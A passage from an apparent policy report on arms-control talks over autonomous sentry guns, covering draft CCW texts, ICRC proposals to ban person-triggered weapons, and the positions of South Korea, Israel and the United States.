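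A fixed sentry gun could meet some of these conditions more easily than most weapons because it stays in one place, its arc is known, and an operator can switch it off over a cable. A limit on engagements could be very useful. If the gun had to stop after one burst until a person released it, a mistake would kill fewer people and an accidental exchange of fire could not escalate by itself. But it is difficult for an operator to deactivate the gun "in a timely manner" when a burst lasts half a second.

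The December draft also said that states should restrict these weapons to "military objects". The draft doesn't define that phrase, but if it excludes people, it would rule out automatic fire at anyone on foot. By August the ICRC was complaining that the text no longer limited the weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars, and that it had no ban on targeting people. Dropping the review of modified weapons in September weakened the text further for sentry guns, because a modification can give a remote gun its automatic mode.

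The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that are triggered by "the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", the same test that the 1997 treaty uses for mines. This would prohibit automatic fire at people in the DMZ, even with an operator watching. Because the proposal covers weapons "designed or used" in this way, it could also prohibit a gun whose automatic mode nobody has switched on. It would not prohibit a turret that fires only at drones.

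### South Korea, Israel and the United States

South Korea has been flexible about the wording. On 3 September its delegate said that it was ready to accept the chair's text "as it is", according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). That version included reliability safeguards that the group later cut, so South Korea was willing to accept a stricter text than the one it got. It also wants the talks to stay in the CCW and to include all the major military powers, which gives each of them a veto.

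South Korea appears less keen on binding rules. RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень* (2026), which relays a report by The Guardian, lists it with France and Germany among the countries that preferred a non-binding deal in November. But IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*, relaying NPR, lists France and Germany among the countries calling for a timetable for binding rules. At least one of the lists is wrong or out of date, so South Korea's place on the RBC-Ukraine list needs confirmation. South Korea did not vote against the General Assembly's resolution in October.

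Israel opposes binding rules. It praised the September report but stressed that the outcome does not decide in advance what form any instrument will take. The United States takes a similar position and proposed non-binding guidelines that would take five years to draft. It welcomed the description of autonomous weapons and the paragraphs on human judgment, and suggested that states voluntarily tell one another how they apply the law of war to such weapons. None of the three governments appears to have said in these talks what the elements would mean for its own border guns.

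The expert group has until 2028 to finish its work. South Korea's first dedicated guard units are due to start in October 2027, so the army will probably have to choose the firing rules for its new remote system before the group agrees on an instrument.
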